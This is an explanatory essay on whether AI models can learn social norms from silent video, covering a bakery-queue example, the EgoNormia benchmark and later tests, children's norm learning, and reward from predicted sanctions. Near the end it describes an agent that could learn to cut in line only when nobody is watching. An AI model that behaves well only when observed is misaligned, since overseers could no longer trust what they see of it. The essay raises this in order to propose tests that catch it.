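Psychologists call what most people in a group do a descriptive norm, and what most of them think one should do an injunctive norm, as *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* explains. The two can differ. Rolling stops seem to be very common among Tesla's drivers, but footage of cars rolling past stop signs doesn't show whether the drivers think this is right. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, write that a shared behavior becomes a social norm when people judge one another by whether they conform to it. A model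 that learns from silent footage has to infer those judgments from people's faces, gestures and later actions.

### A hundred clips of people in line

Suppose a model watches 100 silent clips of customers lining up outside a bakery. At least three explanations fit.

- **A norm:** customers think that people should wait their turn.
- **A habit:** customers line up because they always have, and wouldn't mind if somebody didn't.
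- **A narrow doorway:** only one person can get through at a time.

If each of the three explanations predicts an orderly line in 99% of clips, the clips provide no evidence for one over the others. A model that initially assigned them equal probability would still do so after 10,000 clips.

Other events would distinguish between the three explanations. The percentages below are invented and give the chance of seeing each reaction when the occasion for it arises. The last column gives the probability that a viewer would assign to a norm after seeing the reaction, if they started out thinking all three explanations were equally likely.

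| Event | If norm | If habit | If doorway | Probability of a norm afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone cuts in, and a passerby reproaches them | 40% | 4% | 4% | 83% |
| Someone cuts in by mistake, apologizes and goes to the back | 50% | 10% | 10% | 71% |
| Someone in a hurry ignores a wide gap at the front and walks to the back of a long line | 70% | 35% | 5% | 64% |

If the detour, the reproach and the apology are independent events, seeing all three raises the probability of a norm to about 99%. The detour is mainly evidence against the doorway explanation, while the reproach and the apology are also evidence against habit.

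An objection from the customer directly behind is weak evidence for any one explanation, because that customer loses a place in line and might complain under any of them. *The emergence of human prosociality* points out that people may follow a norm only to avoid punishment. Enforcing the norm when they have nothing to gain is better evidence that they care about it.

Objections are rare in video when people behave well. If someone cuts in during 1% of clips and a passerby objects 40% of the time, one clip in 250 contains an objection. A set of 100 clips has about a two-thirds chance of containing none.

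Behavior cloning could also fail to teach a policy about the reproach, because it trains the policy to copy the recorded person's actions and the reproach comes from someone else. The policy learns from the reproach only if it changes what the recorded person does next. Training a model to predict the next video frames would give it more signal about who gets angry at whom.

A policy that has learned any of the three explanations will line up at this bakery. But at a shop with a wide entrance, a policy that has learned only to avoid jams in doorways might walk straight to the counter, surprising anyone who thought it had learned to wait its turn.

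### Choosing what to do in a first-person video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind of understanding, and it covers situations where norms conflict. It tests vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, on 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 videos from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings of daily life.

In one video, someone's boot is stuck in mud. The model has to choose the best action for the person wearing the camera from five options: step in to help, offer encouragement from a distance, take another route, move to dry ground and let the stuck person use them as an anchor, or "none of the above." The correct choice is to act as an anchor. The model also has to choose the best justification for that action and identify every action that would be sensible.

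Rezaei and colleagues built the questions in four steps.

1. They sampled varied situations from Ego4D.
2. A model wrote one intended answer and three plausible alternatives for each, with a justification for every action.
3. Language models filtered out unsuitable questions, including those that a model could answer without the video.
4. Two people checked each remaining question, and the researchers settled disagreements. Three more people checked a "verified" set of 200 questions.

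People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 53.9% of the time on the full set and 64.7% on the verified set. Always choosing the same option would score 25.3%.

To find out how much the video helped, Rezaei and colleagues also gave models the questions alone or with a written description of the scene.

| Model | Questions only | With a description | With video |
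|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.8% | – | 53.9% |

The scores without video are low partly because the filter removed the questions that were easiest to answer that way. The scores with descriptions are harder to interpret. Rezaei and colleagues see them as proof that language can't capture details such as distance and facial expression, but a more careful description might have closed more of the gap. A fairly small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions, and o3-mini did slightly better with them than GPT-4o did with the video.

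The researchers also read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. They traced more than 70% of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to misreading the scene. The models were especially weak on norms of communication and legibility, such as making one's intentions clear to others. People working beside a robot would need it to follow these norms.

EgoNormia can't show how much a model could learn about norms from video alone, because all these models had also learned from huge amounts of text. A model might recognize the mud from the picture and know from books that people should help. The test also shows the model a video before it answers, but this doesn't show where its knowledge of norms came from.

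Two of the benchmark's limits matter for the bakery example. All the annotators were from the United States, so their answers may not reflect norms elsewhere. The test also leaves out sound, although people usually reproach each other and apologize aloud.

### Later scores, and doubts about the answers

Small open models have improved. *Act2See* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to look up or generate extra video frames while it reasons, which raised its score on the verified set from 48.9% to 51.3%. Both scores are above GPT-4o's 45.5%. Scores for the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find.

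In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 543 EgoNormia questions in which another person was doing something and replaced the answer "none of the above" with that person's action. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 32.4%, and it chose the other person's action 51.6% of the time. When the new answer came from an unrelated video, its accuracy was 62.6%. These percentages seem to cover only the choice of action, so they aren't comparable with the scores above.

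Some of those choices may have been reasonable, since doing what others are doing is often fine. Jung and colleagues therefore wrote 1,000 new questions in which copying is clearly wrong. One shows a baseball game from the umpire's position behind home plate, where choosing to bat would be wrong. GPT-5.4 got 66.1% right, while a person who answered 200 of the questions got 94.5%. Further training on an existing first-person dataset made five open models worse, lowering their average score from 29.9% to 18.2%.

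When the right action depends on a person's role, a model can't reliably infer it from what most people in a scene are doing. Customers at a bakery should stand in line, but the baker shouldn't join them. First-person footage usually shows the camera wearer's hands, and Jung and colleagues suspect that this lets a model work out what the wearer is doing without learning to reason from the wearer's position.

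Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) question EgoNormia's official answers in *NoRA*. In one clip, the camera wearer is mowing a lawn, and the official answer is to rake up the clippings, although the obvious next step is to keep mowing safely. Their reviewers often disagreed with EgoNormia's answers because those answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination.

In their own test, Li and colleagues have a model propose actions for a short clip, without a list of options, and give the visible facts and reasons that support those actions. They compare its response with one written by people, which lists about three reasonable actions per clip. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score of the 12 models in the main comparison, at 0.385 out of 1.

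That low score doesn't mean the model usually behaved badly. Three people who each proposed one action for each of 30 clips averaged only 0.257 against the reference answers, while the 12 models averaged between 0.281 and 0.386 on all 190 clips. Li and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison and that the reference answers leave out some reasonable actions. EgoNormia's human score of 92.4% shows that people agree when they choose from a short list, but they may agree much less when they have to propose an action themselves.

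### What children bring to a single action

Children sometimes infer a rule from far fewer than 100 clips. Rezaei and colleagues cite work by Schmidt and colleagues (2016) as evidence that even young children can manage in settings governed by norms. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* summarizes a finding that children as young as three, after seeing an adult use an object "correctly" only once, protest when someone uses it "incorrectly."

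One action can't prove that a rule exists, because the adult may have preferred to use the object that way. So the child must already expect that there is a right way to do such things. In the bakery example, this would be like starting out nearly sure that the line reflects a norm.

Some of this understanding appears in infancy. Köster and Hepach showed 11-month-olds scenes in which individuals either acted like the rest of a group or didn't, and then met with approval or disapproval. Judging by their pupils, the infants were surprised when a conformist met with disapproval or a nonconformist with approval. By age five, according to the review of sharing norms, children protest violations even in a competitive game where the violation would benefit them, which self-interest can't explain.

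Children can also find out when they are wrong. A child who objects to a harmless way of using a toy may hear an adult say that either way is fine. A model trained on recorded video can't test its guesses this way, so if it inferred a rule from every action it saw once, it would keep many false rules.

Children sometimes give common practice more weight than approval. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction* reports that young children who happened to see a group were influenced more by what it did than by how it reacted. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) report in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* that children also adapt quickly to what is normal locally.

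A video model might learn the link between conformity and approval from enough footage of people reacting to one another. To test this with a rule that no text describes, researchers could film a group using an unfamiliar tool in one of two equally good ways, train a network on silent footage alone, and then show it somebody using the tool the other way. If the network has learned how norms work, it should assign a higher probability to a frown than to a smile. Comparing its loss on the two reactions would closely parallel measuring infants' pupils.

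### What speech and captions add

In silent video, choosing an item because of a convention could look the same as choosing it because of a preference, but a few words of explanation can tell the viewer which it is. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. Each child chose some items and then heard somebody endorse different ones, either as what people conventionally use or as a personal preference. The children gave up their own choice more often when they heard a convention, even if the speaker was another child.

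The Minecraft agent's main training used no sound, so it missed anything players said about how people should play. In a preliminary experiment, Baker and colleagues split captioned videos into 30-second pieces. They converted the words spoken in each piece, plus the line before and the line after, into a list of 4,096 numbers, and gave the agent the same list for every frame in that piece.

They then tested seven sentences in 1,000 five-minute games each. The effects described earlier on exploring and collecting seeds also appeared for wood and dirt. "I'm going to find water" made the agent travel farther. But telling it to pick flowers or hunt didn't work, and "I'm going to make a house" led to no visible progress on one. Baker and colleagues conclude that the control was still too weak to be useful.

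All seven sentences describe what a player intends to do rather than what players should do, so the experiment doesn't show whether captions can teach norms. The method might even teach some norms backward, because a player who says "I really shouldn't take this" is often about to take it. An agent trained to do what players do around those words could become more likely to steal when given them.

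To avoid this, a model would have to treat the sentence as a judgment of the action, not as a clue to what comes next. For future work, Baker and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the player's comments as well as their keypresses. Developers could then check whether it predicts disapproving comments after theft. *VideoNorms* (2025) begins to measure such understanding by testing whether models can use speech and body language to tell when people in videos from two cultures follow or violate norms.

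### Who films, and what they post

People who know they are being filmed may behave more as they think they should. Ego4D's contributors had agreed to record themselves, and many were alone. Its Tokyo recordings, for example, show people cooking at home or doing crafts. Someone cooking alone can't offend anyone or be reproached for it, so hundreds of hours of such footage may show very little about how people treat one another.

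People also choose which recordings to post. Someone who loses their temper in a bakery will probably delete their own clip, but a bystander may be eager to post theirs. Suppose that 1% of recorded visits contain an argument about the line, and that people are 50 times as likely to post those as other visits. Arguments would then make up about 34% of the posted clips.

A policy that copied those clips would argue far too often. But the clips would be much better than a typical sample for learning what people disapprove of, since they would contain many more reproaches. Developers could use them to train a model that recognizes disapproval, and train the policy on a more typical sample.

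Players who record Minecraft tutorials choose what to demonstrate, so their videos may be a fairly good guide to how players think the game should be played. But griefers, who wreck other players' houses, also choose what to post, and their viewers may applaud. A model that treats any applause as a sign that the behavior is acceptable could learn that griefing is too.

### Learning from other people's reproaches

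A model could learn social norms from sanctions, the ways people punish or reward one another's behavior. For example, developers could train a network to predict from a few seconds of video whether someone is about to object. During reinforcement fine-tuning, the agent would lose reward for actions that the network predicts are likely to draw an objection.

The network could learn a norm even if people don't object every time someone breaks it. For example, if passersby reproach 40% of people who cut in line and almost nobody who waits, it can learn that cutting in is worse.

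Norms that almost nobody breaks would be harder to learn. Ordinary bakery footage probably never shows a customer climbing over the counter, so it never shows anyone being reproached for it. Video may therefore show the fewest reproaches for breaking the strongest norms. This matters because reward training can make an agent often do things that are rare in the video.

The agent could also learn to avoid being caught. If it loses reward only when an objection is likely, it earns the most reward by cutting in line when nobody is looking. Developers could reduce this by scoring every action as though an unaffected bystander had seen it. They should also test the agent in an empty shop where it can see people waiting outside, because good behavior in front of others doesn't show whether it has learned to respect the line or only to avoid being caught.

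### What people say and what they do

People state their norms outright in text, which may be a reason to train on it, but text also contains a great deal of moral talk that people don't practice. The review of sharing norms describes an experiment in which German children aged six to nine were more likely to share when told to share as they thought they ought to than when told to share as they wished. A model trained only on their opinions about sharing would predict that they are more generous than they are.

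An agent that has to anticipate people needs to know what they actually do. If it had learned about driving only from the rules, it would expect the car ahead to stop fully at every stop sign. Footage would show it that drivers don't always do this. People also write about how they and their neighbors behave, but those accounts are limited to what the writer noticed and was willing to admit.

Knowing a norm also doesn't guarantee acting on it. *NoRA* criticizes most tests of AI for measuring only moral judgment, not whether it guides what a system does. *NormAct* (2026) gives agents tasks with unstated social rules and finds that they struggle to work out and follow the rules while pursuing a goal. Cues suited to the situation helped the agents both follow the rules and succeed at the tasks.

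Reminders also helped on EgoNormia, where five examples from similar situations raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%. Randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41.3%. Some of these failures may therefore come from failing to retrieve the right norm, which more footage of people behaving well wouldn't necessarily fix.

An agent could use footage to predict what other people will do and norms stated in text to limit its own behavior. At the stop sign, it would expect the car ahead to roll through but would still stop itself.
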